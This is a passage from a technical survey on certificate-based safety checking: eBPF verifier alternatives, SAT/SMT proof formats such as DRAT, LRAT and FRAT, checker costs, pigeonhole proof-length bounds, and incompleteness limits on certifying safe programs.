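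Fink and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have built a prototype of this approach. Its certificates contain loop invariants, limits on pointers and relations between values, and its checker accepts only a fixed set of eBPF-specific steps. In early experiments, the prototype performed particularly well on larger programs, where the current verifier has to explore many paths. So far it handles only a subset of eBPF.

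A replacement for the existing verifier has to restate the entire safety policy. The policy covers every instruction, every function that eBPF programs may call and every resource they may hold, and it changes as Linux changes. Fink regards this as a central design problem and asks whether anyone could maintain such a policy. BCF avoids the problem by keeping the existing verifier, which already contains the policy, though only as code. This makes BCF easier to adopt, but any bug in that verifier can still let an unsafe program through.

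### The case for a safe language instead

Jia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Kernel extension verification is untenable* that the verifier has become a liability. It is complex and has grown piecemeal, leading to bugs and security holes. It is also too restrictive, so Linux developers have added helper functions, ordinary operating-system code that an eBPF program can call to do what the verifier would not let it do directly. The verifier does not check the code inside these functions, and some of them are unsafe.

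*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025) presents an alternative, Rex, under an earlier name. Programmers write extensions in the safe part of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and no separate verifier examines the result. A small runtime system handles what the compiler cannot guarantee, for example by stopping a program that runs too long. Rex is meant to close the "language-verifier gap", the difference between what a programming language treats as safe and what the verifier accepts.

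*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example of this gap. A C program passes a network queue's number to a function that adds 1, and then returns the last bit of the result. The program is harmless, but when the compiler's optimisations are off, the verifier rejects it for using a register as an address when the verifier has classified that register as a plain number. The problem isn't visible in the C code. BCF can remove some rejections of this kind, but a programmer still can't tell from the rules of C whether a program will load.

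The main objection to Rex is that the host must trust the Rust compiler and whoever ran it, because it has no other evidence that the compiled code is safe. In *Is BPF just a worse version of WebAssembly?*, LWN editor daroc (2025) sees this as the important difference from eBPF, where ideally the operating-system kernel does the checking and nothing outside it has to be trusted. Cai and colleagues add that the Rust runtime becomes part of the trusted computing base.

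The strength of this objection depends on who loads the programs. Administrators who compile their own extensions are trusting a compiler, much as they already do for Linux itself, but if an application comes with its own compiled extension, they would have to trust a stranger's build. Sun's patches make BCF available only to privileged users, so at first it would mostly serve people who are already trusted a good deal, and for them the check protects mainly against mistakes.

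BCF does not address the complaint about helper functions. A certificate shows that a program calls a helper in a permitted way, not that the helper's own code is correct. A more precise verifier might reduce the demand for new helpers, but only for those added because the verifier was imprecise.

Sun and Su's *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* largely agrees with Jia and colleagues about bugs in the verifier. It describes the verifier as complicated and error-prone, and says that frequent updates keep introducing new soundness bugs. It proposes enforcing the verifier's approximations while the program runs, so that a wrong conclusion at loading time does not lead to an unsafe access. Xiang's *ePass* (2025) also adds run-time checks, both to admit safe programs that the verifier rejects and to catch violations that it misses. Such checks slow down every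 run, as they did in the packet filters of the 1990s.

In *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025) instead propose small languages for particular tasks, designed so that every valid program passes the existing verifier. They found that three existing languages are compatible with this requirement. Programmers using such a language would never see a false rejection, but could write only the extensions it was designed to express.

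## How certificates are written and what they cost

A certificate can be much longer than the argument a person would give, as cvc5's 715-step proof about a seven-line program showed. A certificate's length depends on its format as well as on the fact it proves. The format determines which steps a proof may use and how much detail the producer must write down. The checker has to work out whatever the producer omits.

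### Adding up inequalities

Suppose a job needs at least 2 hours on one machine and at least 1 hour on another. Each machine uses one unit of electricity an hour, and only 2 units are available. If x and y are the hours on the two machines, then x + y ≤ 2, 2 ≤ x and 1 ≤ y. Adding the three inequalities gives x + y + 3 ≤ x + y + 2, which simplifies to 1 ≤ 0, so no schedule can meet all three constraints.

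The certificate is the list of multipliers 1, 1, 1, which specifies how many times to count each inequality. If the second machine used 2 units an hour and 3 units were available, the first inequality would be x + 2y ≤ 3. The multipliers would then be 1, 1, 2, and the sum would again simplify to 1 ≤ 0.

A list of multipliers that proves a set of linear inequalities has no solution is called a Farkas certificate, after the mathematician Gyula Farkas. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, since a negative one would reverse its inequality. It then multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that the variables cancel and leave a false statement. Farkas proved that suitable multipliers exist whenever no real numbers satisfy the inequalities. With n variables, at most n + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero, so the certificate stays short.

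Constraints on whole numbers are harder to refute. No whole number satisfies 2x = 1, but x = ½ does, so multipliers alone cannot refute the equation. A certificate for whole numbers therefore needs other steps, such as rounding.

### Refuting a formula clause by clause

SAT solvers work with true/false variables. Their input is a list of clauses, each of which offers alternatives, at least one of which must be true. No values of x and y satisfy these four clauses:

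1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A checker could try all four combinations of values for two variables, but a thousand variables have too many combinations to try. The solver instead derives new clauses from the old ones until it reaches the empty clause, which cannot be true because it has no alternatives.

The earliest proofs of this kind used resolution, in which each step combines two clauses into a new one. In *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues explain that resolution proofs are easy to check but hard for modern solvers to produce. Some solvers also use techniques that resolution cannot express.

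With reverse unit propagation (RUP), the solver only has to write down each new clause. To check a new clause, the checker assumes that all of that clause's alternatives are false. It then looks for an existing clause with only one alternative that could still be true, and sets that alternative to true. It repeats this step until all the alternatives in some clause are false. The assumption therefore contradicts the existing clauses, so the new clause follows from them.

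Two steps are enough for the example:

- **Clause 5: x.** Suppose x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, so both alternatives in clause 2 are false.
- **Clause 6: the empty clause.** Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then makes y true, so both alternatives in clause 4 are false.

Two common formats, DRAT and LRAT, record these steps differently. In both, 1 stands for x, 2 would stand for y, and 0 ends a list.

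| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Add x | 1 0 | 5 1 0 1 2 0 |
| Add the empty clause | 0 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 |

The first LRAT line gives the new clause the number 5, states the clause, and ends with the hints 1 and 2, which are the clauses to use, in order. A DRAT checker has to find those two clauses itself. That is easy with four clauses, but in a large formula a single step can require thousands of propagations. An LRAT checker goes straight to the clauses in the hints and rejects the proof if they do not lead to a contradiction.

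Both formats also allow clauses that do not follow from the formula. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable z to stand for "x and y". It adds "z, or not x, or not y", followed by "not z, or x" and "not z, or y". The original formula does not constrain z, but any solution of that formula also satisfies the new clauses once z is set to the value of "x and y".

The rule that permits this is called RAT, for resolution asymmetric tautology. The solver picks one alternative in the new clause, such as "not z" in "not z, or x". The checker combines the new clause with each clause that contains the opposite, z, and drops z and "not z" from the result. Each combination must pass the RUP check. In this example the only combination is "x, or not x, or not y", which is always true.

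Proofs also contain deletions, which remove clauses that the solver no longer needs. Neither a deletion nor an addition that the checker accepts can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. So if a proof reaches the empty clause, the original formula is unsatisfiable.

### Who finds the hints

In 2016, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that solvers would need much more time and memory to write LRAT directly. They used the untrusted program DRAT-trim as a converter. It reads a DRAT proof, searches for the missing hints, removes unnecessary steps and writes an LRAT proof for a small checker. DRAT-trim might turn a faulty DRAT proof into a correct LRAT proof, but this would be harmless because the checker relies only on the LRAT proof.

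The converter still has to search. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2021) reports that checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the problem, while checking an LRAT proof takes negligible time. Much of the search is unnecessary, since the solver already had the list of clauses it used to derive each new one.

Baek and colleagues designed the FRAT format, in which the solver records the hints that are easy to record and leaves the rest to the converter. They tested it on 96 problems from the 2019 SAT Race, using a modified version of the solver CaDiCaL. The solver became about 6% slower, but the median conversion time fell by 84%. At the median, solving and conversion together took about 54% as long as with DRAT. The new converter also needed 5.4% as much memory. They excluded a 97th problem from the comparison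 because DRAT-trim ran out of memory on it.

The overhead that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues feared has largely disappeared. CaDiCaL can now write LRAT without a converter. For *Happy Ending* (2024), Heule and Scheucher sent CaDiCaL's output to the verified checker cake_lpr while the solver was still running, which barely slowed the computation. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking LRAT proofs is now faster than solving the problems with CaDiCaL.

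Hints also make it easier to divide the work among processors. The checker can verify step 6 before step 5, as long as it eventually verifies both and each step uses only earlier clauses. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a verified checker that does this for proofs containing only RUP steps. On one thread it was about as fast as lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker, and on eight threads it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. These figures are rough because Philipp ran the tests on a laptop that was also doing other work.

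### Proofs measured in terabytes

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to find how far you can colour the whole numbers from 1 red or blue without giving three numbers with a² + b² = c² the same colour. For example, 3, 4 and 5 must not all be red. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. The squares of each pair add up to 7,825², so 7,825 cannot have either colour.

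The certificate for 7,824 is a colouring, which fits into less than a kilobyte at one bit per number. The proof for 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes in DRAT format and 14 terabytes after compression, which was still too large to share easily. Heule and his co-workers instead published 68 gigabytes of files showing how they had split the problem into smaller cases. With these, others could regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours.

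The original computation took about 35,000 processor-hours, and checking took 16,000. But most of the 35,000 hours went into splitting the problem into a million parts. The final solving phase averaged 48 seconds per part, while checking averaged 61 seconds.

Checking took even more computing time in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), which used a checker with a soundness proof in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Regenerating the proof took 508 processor-days and produced 175 terabytes. Adding hints in GRIT, a predecessor of LRAT that does not support RAT, took another 871 processor-days and increased the size to 389 terabytes. The verified checker then ran for 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as regenerating the proof.

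The GRIT format was probably not the main reason the verified checker was slow. An unverified GRIT checker written in C was on average about a hundred times faster than DRAT-trim on other problems. The verified checker used slower data structures from the Coq development and timed out on 20 of 280 competition problems. It finished all of them after the researchers replaced its sets with the ones built into the programming language OCaml.

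More recent checkers are much faster. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) compares several of them on proofs about Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that must appear in large enough structures. Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, turns an accepted certificate into a theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

| Checker | Has a soundness proof | Time for a 276 MB proof | Time for a 58.7 GB proof |
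|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | yes | 0.8 seconds | not reported |
| lrat-check | no | 2.8 seconds | 10.8 minutes |
| cake_lpr | yes | 12.7 seconds | 43 minutes |
| lrat-catcher | yes | 20.9 seconds | 54 minutes |

The solver took 294 minutes to produce the larger proof, and even the slowest check took less than a fifth of that. The fastest checker on the smaller proof was a verified one, although it read a more compact binary version. When lrat-catcher checked the larger proof while the solver was producing it, the whole run took 347 minutes, 18% longer than solving alone.

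The checker also doesn't have to keep a whole proof in memory, because the deletions mark which clauses it can discard. In a 491-gigabyte proof, at most 0.2% of the clauses were in use at once. Regularly clearing the space left by deleted clauses cut lrat-catcher's peak memory from 23 gigabytes to less than 4, but increased its processor time by 45%.

Szeider also repeated the computation from *Happy Ending*, which shows that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The new run produced 174 terabytes of certificates, almost as much as the regenerated triples proof, and lrat-catcher checked them without storing any. On a sample of the work, checking took about a quarter of the solver's processor time, compared with five times the solver's time in 2016. This comparison is rough because the problems, solvers and computers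 were all different.

If nobody stores a proof, anyone who wants to check it later has to run the solver again. Published instructions for regenerating the proof help only while they remain available, and Szeider found in August 2026 that the link to the 68-gigabyte archive no longer worked.

### Proofs about numbers and costs

SMT solvers combine the two kinds of certificate described so far. They treat each inequality as a true/false variable and use a SAT solver to find a combination of values. If arithmetic rules out that combination, another part of the SMT solver adds a clause to exclude it. In the machine example, the clause would be "not x + y ≤ 2, or not x ≥ 2, or not y ≥ 1". RUP cannot justify this clause because it treats the inequalities as unrelated variables, but the multipliers 1, 1, 1 can justify it. The rest of the proof can then use the clause like any other.

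Philipp extended the SMT solver z3 to produce certificates of this kind, and checkers confirmed 3,726 of its answers in about as long as the program verifier using z3 had taken. The certificates must also cover the solver's other work, such as simplifying the formula and applying "for all" statements to particular values. If z3 cannot justify a step, it marks a hole in the proof, and the checker rejects any proof whose conclusion depends on a hole.

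The solver cvc5, which produced the certificates for BCF, can write proofs in several formats, including the SMT proof format Alethe. The program Carcara checks Alethe proofs and can fill in missing details, and lean-smt reconstructs cvc5's proofs in Lean. Philipp notes that Carcara is unverified and skips some steps, while lean-smt covers only part of what the solver can do.

Recording what the solver did can be much cheaper than turning the record into a complete proof. *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019) measured both costs for cvc5's predecessor, on problems about binary numbers of fixed length. With a limit of 600 seconds per problem and proofs based on LRAT, the results were:

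| What the solver had to do | Problems completed |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 20,767 |
| Solve it and record the steps | 20,736 |
| Solve it and produce the proof | 14,088 |
| Solve it, produce the proof and check it | 12,877 |

Recording the steps reduced the number of problems solved by only 31, but producing the proofs reduced it by more than 6,600. Producing the proofs took over 8 gigabytes of memory for about 30% of the solved problems. The figures are old and concern one kind of problem, but they show why low overhead for recording steps does not guarantee low overhead for certificates.

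Proofs about optimisation need to show that no better solution exists. Suppose the warehouse wants to store as many as possible of acid, bleach and ammonia in one room, but any two of them react. Let a, b and c be 1 for each chemical in the room and 0 otherwise. Then a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1. Storing only the acid gives a total of 1. Adding the three inequalities and dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5. The total has to be a whole number, so the room can hold at most one of the chemicals.

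The last step uses rounding, which Farkas certificates lack. Without it, the best possible bound is 1.5, because setting a, b and c to ½ satisfies all three inequalities. Proofs that combine addition, multiplication, and division with rounding are called cutting-plane proofs, since rounding cuts off fractional solutions like this one. VeriPB is a format and checker for such proofs. To certify an optimum, the producer supplies a solution and a proof that no solution is better.

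Cutting-plane proofs can also support parity reasoning (reasoning about whether an odd or even number of variables are true). Baek and colleagues report that solvers in SAT competitions turned parity reasoning off because the DRAT proofs were too hard to write or took too long. So requiring certificates in a particular format can make the solver less capable. The choice of format also matters because some formulas have no resolution proof of manageable size, however good the solver is.

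Philipp measured how much writing richer proofs slows clingo, a solver that works with rules and can search for an optimal solution. Philipp's version of clingo writes certificates that include cutting-plane steps modelled on VeriPB's, and solving takes about 1.16 times as long with proof output on. In 322 of 16,015 test runs, clingo did not produce a proof because the format did not support the chosen options.

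### Shorter proofs and shared formats

The certificates in Necula and Lee's experiments were two to three times as large as the programs they came with. Necula and Rahul found a much shorter form in *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (2001). Their checker builds the proof itself, and the certificate only records which rule to use wherever more than one is possible. A choice between two rules takes one bit, and a step with only one possible rule takes none. For proofs of type safety in compiled Java programs, the certificates averaged 12% of the size of the code.

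A DRAT proof is short because it leaves out choices, so the checker has to search. Necula and Rahul's certificates keep the choices and leave out what follows from them, such as the formula that results from applying a rule. They can therefore be short without requiring much search. But the checker needs the machinery to construct a proof, which adds to the trusted computing base.

A proof can also leave out routine calculations, such as the multiplication behind 17 × 23 = 391, because the checker can do them itself. Logicians call this the Poincaré principle. Chihani, Miller and Renaud, in *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*, point out that it causes difficulties when the calculation is complex, because a fast algorithm would become part of the trusted computing base, while a simple one inside the checker might take too long.

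*Foundational proof certificates in first-order logic*, by Chihani, Miller and Renaud, proposes a single proof kernel that can check many kinds of proof, so that each prover and format doesn't need its own checker. Some steps require no choice. To prove "A and B", for instance, the kernel proves A and then B. But to prove "A or B" it has to pick one of them, and to prove that some object has a property it must be given the object.

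For these choices, the proof kernel runs small programs called experts, which look up the answer in the certificate. Others, called clerks, keep track of the proof's progress. To support a new format, someone writes clerks and experts for it and leaves the proof kernel unchanged. Nobody has to trust these additions, because they can only guide the proof kernel's use of its own rules.

An expert can also leave a choice open. If the certificate doesn't specify which object has the property, the proof kernel can search for one. The certificate is then shorter, but checking it may take longer. The producer can choose how much detail to include, much as a solver can with the hints in FRAT.

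Chihani and colleagues showed how the same proof kernel could check both resolution proofs and natural deduction, the style of proof in many logic textbooks. Their definition for resolution also accepts some steps that are not proper resolution. The theorem still follows from the kernel's rules, so this does not affect soundness, but acceptance does not show that the producer followed the rules of resolution.

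The proof kernel is written in λProlog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules and the computer searches for a way to satisfy them. This keeps the kernel close to the mathematical rules it implements, so people can compare the two. But they also have to trust the λProlog system, including its compiler and search procedure. An LRAT checker handles only one kind of problem, but it needs no search procedure, and this simplicity makes it practical to check terabytes of proof.

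## Safe relaxations that have no short certificate, or none at all

Some safe relaxations will never pass the gate, however capable the producer is. For some of them, every certificate in the host's format is too long to write down. Others have no certificate that a sound checker would accept.

### Claims that no bad case exists

Most of the obligations so far have the form "no bad case exists". BCF's certificates, for example, prove that no input takes the program down a certain path and then violates the failed check. One bad input is enough to refute such a claim if it is false, but a certificate that it is true has to cover every input.

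Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, studied how long such certificates have to be for tautologies, which are formulas that are true for every setting of their true/false variables. They defined a proof system as any sound and complete way of checking proofs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the proof's length. Resolution and the systems in logic textbooks fit this definition. Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, points out that some algebraic calculations and whole mathematical theories fit it too.

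Their theorem is that some proof system has a short proof of every tautology exactly when NP equals coNP. "Short" again means no longer than a fixed power of the claim's length. The argument has two directions:

- Suppose such a system exists. A list of clauses has no solution exactly when its negation is a tautology, so every unsolvable list has a short certificate. Any question in NP can be translated quickly into a question about whether such a list has a solution. So every "no" answer to a question in NP has a short certificate, which makes NP equal to coNP.
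- Suppose NP equals coNP. "Is this formula a tautology?" is in coNP, because one bad setting certifies a "no". It would then also be in NP, so every tautology would have a short certificate and a fast checker for it. By definition, that checker is a proof system.

Most theorists conjecture that NP and coNP differ. If they do, the shortest certificates for some true obligations grow faster than any fixed power of the obligation's length, whichever format the host picks. A better producer could not find shorter certificates, because none would exist.

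The theorem is about growth, so it does not show that any particular obligation is hard. A host could even reduce a hard claim's certificate to a single line by adding the claim to the proof rules, but someone would have to establish the claim first.

Cook and Reckhow's conjecture that no conventional proof system has short proofs of every tautology may be wrong. According to Krajíček, nobody has ruled out such short proofs even for the ordinary textbook systems. For weaker systems, researchers have found specific formulas that require long proofs.

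### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

Suppose a factory's power supply can run only ten of its eleven pumps at once. The conservative default is that a pump may start only when a central controller approves. A proposed relaxation lets a pump start without approval if it holds one of ten tokens. The obligation is that the eleven pumps never all run at once. In a bad case, each of the eleven pumps would hold a different token.

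This is impossible by the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each hole takes at most one. To write the principle as clauses, use one variable for each pigeon and hole, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. With four pigeons and three holes there are 12 variables and two kinds of clause:

- Each pigeon is in hole 1, hole 2 or hole 3. This takes 4 clauses.
- For each hole and each pair of pigeons, at least one of the two is not in that hole. Four pigeons form 6 pairs, so three holes take 18 clauses.

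The total is 22 clauses, and no setting satisfies all of them. Eleven pigeons and ten holes give 11 clauses of the first kind and 10 × 55 of the second, or 561 in total.

A person sees at once that pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are more pigeons than holes, but resolution, which combines two clauses at a time, needs very long proofs to show this. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof is not bounded by any fixed power of the formula's length. Later work states the bound as exponential in the number of holes. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) notes that exponential length is also enough, so the shortest proofs are roughly that long. The obvious argument counts pigeons and holes, but a clause can only list alternatives, so stating a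 count takes many clauses.

A wider safety margin does not guarantee a short certificate. Buss and Turán (1988), in *Resolution Proofs of Generalized Pigeonhole Principles*, proved an exponential lower bound on the size of resolution proofs even when there are, say, twice as many pigeons as holes.

In 1976 Stephen Cook found short proofs of the pigeonhole principle by allowing new definitions. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) describes his method. For four pigeons and three holes, the proof starts by assuming that the pigeons fit with at most one in each hole. It then removes pigeon 4 and hole 3. If another pigeon was in hole 3, it moves to the hole that pigeon 4 left. Three pigeons now fit into two holes. Repeating the step puts two pigeons into one hole, which contradicts the assumption.

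The proof introduces new variables for the positions after each move. For example, "pigeon 1 is now in hole 2" means that pigeon 1 was already in hole 2, or pigeon 1 was in hole 3 and pigeon 4 was in hole 2. The proof derives the clauses of the smaller problem from these definitions, then repeats the process.

Cook and Reckhow show that a textbook system without the definitions can follow the same argument, but its proofs must include each new position in full. This triples the length of the formulas in every round. Going from ten holes to one takes nine rounds, so the longest formulas would grow by a factor of almost 20,000.

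The DRAT format already allows such definitions. Grosof and colleagues used its full RAT rule to shorten Cook's proof. Instead of comparing every pair of pigeons in a hole, their proof handles the pigeons in small groups and adds a variable that records whether the groups so far are empty. Their formulas for the lengths of the two proofs give these numbers:

| Holes | Clauses in the problem | Clauses added by Cook's proof | Clauses added by the shorter proof |
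|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 52 | 39 |
| 10 | 561 | 3,685 | 2,092 |
| 100 | 505,101 | 26,169,100 | 2,456,527 |

The leading solvers CaDiCaL and Kissat did not find proofs like these when Grosof and colleagues gave them the problem. On such formulas, they essentially search only for resolution proofs. Their proofs grew exponentially and were far longer than both handmade proofs once there were more than ten holes. Stating the problem with the more efficient clauses shortened the solvers' proofs, but they still grew exponentially. Some specialised solvers do find proofs whose length grows roughly with the cube of the number of holes. So a gate can reject a safe proposal even when a short certificate exists in the gate's format, because the producer's solver searches for the wrong kind of proof.

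Counting clauses also understates the checker's work. At 71 holes, the shorter proof adds about 870,000 clauses, and DRAT-trim took more than ten minutes to check it. Many steps require a chain of deductions that gets longer as the number of holes increases.

### Richer languages and larger checkers

Cutting-plane proofs, which can add inequalities and round the result, can count directly. For one hole, let a, b, c and d be 1 for each of the four pigeons in it and 0 otherwise. No two pigeons may share the hole, so a + b ≤ 1, and the same applies to every other pair. Then a + b + c ≤ 1, by the same argument that allowed only one of three reacting chemicals into a storeroom. Doubling this inequality and adding a + d ≤ 1, b + d ≤ 1 and c + d ≤ 1 gives 3(a + b + c + d) ≤ 5. The total is therefore a whole number no greater than 1⅔, so it is at most 1.

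The three holes therefore contain at most three pigeons. But each of the four pigeons is in at least one hole, so adding the inequalities gives 4 ≤ 3. For eleven pigeons and ten holes, the same method takes nine rounding steps per hole, 90 in all, and one final addition.

Unlike a resolution checker, a checker for these proofs needs arithmetic on large whole numbers. In general, a richer proof language can make certificates much shorter but requires a larger checker. The checker may need to grow only slightly, though. To allow Cook's definitions, it mainly has to confirm that each new variable has not been used before, and proof size then grows as a fixed power instead of exponentially. A richer language is not always necessary. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) gives short proofs in the ordinary textbook systems, without added definitions, by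 expressing the counting argument in their formulas.

Stronger systems have hard formulas too. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, considers resolution over parities, whose proofs can also state whether an odd or even number of variables are true. The bit pigeonhole formula writes each pigeon's hole as a binary number. Braun's bound applies only from 2³² holes (about 4.3 billion) upwards, and at that size any proof needs more than 10⁵⁵ lines. The bound therefore doesn't directly apply to formulas of ordinary size. The result is also new, and Braun credits Claude and GPT models with substantial assistance.

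Randomly generated formulas can also be hard. Each clause contains three variables chosen at random, each negated with a probability of one half. With enough clauses per variable, the formula almost certainly has no solution. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, for any fixed number of clauses per variable, the shortest resolution proof of this almost certainly grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to *A Dichotomy Theorem for the Resolution Complexity of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, the proofs get shorter with more clauses per variable but still grow exponentially. The paper adds that virtually every solver used in practice to prove that a formula has no solution is based on resolution, so these bounds limit how fast such solvers can be. Carenini extends the exponential bound in *Random 3-CNF Formulas Are Hard for k-DNF Resolution* to a stronger system,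 in which an alternative in a clause can be a small group of conditions that must all hold.

### A safe program that no certificate can cover

All the claims so far have a proof, however long, because a proof can always go through every setting of the variables. Claims about what a program will do over an unlimited run may have no proof.

Take a safety policy that forbids writing to a certain file, and any checker that always answers "accept" or "reject". Now consider the following program, D, which can reconstruct its own text by a standard programming technique:

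1. Go through all possible certificates, shortest first, and run the checker on each one together with the text of D.
2. If the checker accepts a certificate, write to the forbidden file.

If the checker accepted some certificate for D, then D would eventually find it and write to the file, so the checker would have accepted a false claim. A sound checker therefore accepts no certificate for D, and D searches forever without writing to the file. So D is safe, but it has no certificate.

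The same argument shows that no machine can list all the safe programs. A machine can list the certified ones by going through every pair of a program and a certificate and printing the program whenever the checker accepts. If a machine could list every safe program, the host could use a program's position in that list as its certificate. The checker would run the list up to that position and compare the two programs. This checker would be sound and complete, which D rules out.

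A machine can list every unsafe program by running all programs in turns, a few steps at a time, and printing each one that violates the policy. So every violation has a certificate, the run that leads to it, just as one bad input refutes the claim that no bad input exists.

D is artificial, but more natural programs can have a similar problem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that searches for a counterexample and erases the disk if it finds one is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so a certificate of its safety would have to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1742.

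This limit does not apply to every gate. Both programs may search forever and need unlimited memory, whereas Necula and Lee's packet filters could only jump forwards and BCF's obligations concern numbers of fixed size. The filters and the obligations therefore have finitely many possible inputs, so a complete set of proof rules can prove every true obligation, although the proof may be far too long to use. The same is true in principle of any real computer, since its memory is finite.

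### What stronger axioms add

Many checkers accept proofs from a fixed list of axioms. If a program can list those axioms, and they are consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) implies that some true statement about whole numbers has no proof from them. The safety of D can be such a statement, because certificates can be encoded as numbers, and D is safe exactly when no number encodes a certificate that the checker accepts for D.

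The host can add an axiom stating that the old checker is sound. The argument above then becomes a short proof that D is safe. But adding the axiom creates a new checker. A version of D that searches through the new checker's certificates is also safe and has no certificate either.

Even when every true claim has a proof, there may be no way to compute in advance how long the proof could be. First-order logic adds "for all" and "there is" to propositional logic, and every statement that is true in all interpretations has a proof in it. If a program could calculate, from a statement's length, a maximum length for its shortest proof, a machine could determine whether the statement has a proof by testing every string up to that length. But no algorithm can determine this for every statement, so no computable function bounds the lengths of these proofs, as Pudlak (1998) observes in *The Lengths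 of Proofs*. Any fixed limit on the size of certificates will therefore exclude some provable obligations. For propositional logic, a computable bound does exist, but the smallest one known is exponential.

Stronger axioms can also shorten proofs of statements that the old axioms already prove. An example is the statement "this statement has no proof in system T with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", assuming that T proves only true statements. If the statement had such a proof, it would be false, so it has none and is therefore true. T can prove it by checking every shorter string, but that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. A system that can also assume that T proves only true statements can use the short argument in this paragraph instead.

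In 1936 Gödel announced a general result of this kind, his speed-up theorem. It concerns a sequence of systems that starts with arithmetic about numbers, then adds sets of numbers, then sets of such sets, and so on. For any computable function f, each system proves some theorem of the previous one in k steps, where the previous one needs more than f(k). Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, notes that Gödel never published a proof and that others later proved the theorem for length measured in symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for length measured in steps, as in Gödel's version, with ordinary addition and multiplication.

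Pudlak gives a more concrete example, the claim that no proof of at most n symbols in a sufficiently strong theory of arithmetic T derives a contradiction. Any proof of this claim in T has length at least some fixed power of n. If we add the axiom that T is consistent, the length of the shortest proof grows only with the number of digits in n. But someone has to trust that axiom, and if a host adds an axiom that contradicts the others, the checker will accept a proof of anything.

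### Choosing proposals that have proofs

One objection is that these results concern worst cases. People who write a safe program usually have a reason to think it is safe, and that reason is short enough to keep in mind. Pudlak wrote in 1998 that researchers could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems. The pigeonhole principle in resolution is an example of the second case. So as of 1998, no one had proved that any ordinary safety claim requires a very long certificate in a strong proof language.

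The lack of such proofs is only weak evidence that short certificates exist, since lower bounds are hard to prove. Practical results are better evidence. Necula and Lee obtained proofs for all of their packet filters, and BCF removed most of the rejections in Sun's tests. Where Touchstone had to leave bounds checks in, it was because facts about the program were missing, not because the proofs were too long.

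These successes partly reflect the choice of tasks. The packet filters had no loops, and Touchstone compiled a language that already enforced the policy. A program found by automatic search might be safe for no reason that anyone could state briefly. Random formulas show that this can happen, at least for resolution. Almost all random formulas with enough clauses per variable have no solution, but very few have a short resolution proof of that.

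When a search for a proof fails, the producer often cannot tell whether the claim is false, has no proof, or could be proved with more time. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss discusses in his 2021 talk, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If the time grew in proportion to n or n², one could choose n so large that a negative answer would make further thought pointless. Nobody has found such a method. If one exists, every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

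But the producer does not have to keep searching, because it can change the proposal. In the pump example, it could replace the tokens with a counter. A pump may start only if the counter is below ten, and starting it adds one to the counter in the same indivisible step. Stopping a pump subtracts one. The certificate proves that the counter always equals the number of running pumps and never exceeds ten:

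- Both numbers are 0 at the beginning.
- A start adds one to both, and it happens only if the counter is at most nine.
- A stop subtracts one from both.

The proof has the same three parts for eleven pumps or eleven thousand, and it doesn't depend on which pump holds which token. A similar change makes the Goldbach program's safety independent of the conjecture if the program prints the counterexample instead of erasing the disk. The run-time tests that Necula and Lee's producers could add serve the same purpose.

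These changes have drawbacks. A run-time test may refuse an action that would have been safe. All the pumps have to share the counter, which brings back some of the central coordination that the tokens were meant to avoid. Reformulating doesn't always help, either. The solvers' pigeonhole proofs still grew exponentially with the more efficient clauses. Sometimes the producer cannot change the program, for example because it has only the machine code of a finished product. It can then look for a proof in a richer language, if the host's checker supports one, or accept the conservative default.

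## What interaction, randomness and cryptography add

Every checker described so far reads a finished certificate. A checker that can also ask randomly chosen questions can verify claims for which nobody knows a short written certificate, but it has a small chance of accepting a false claim. Complexity theorists call this exchange an interactive proof and the producer the prover.

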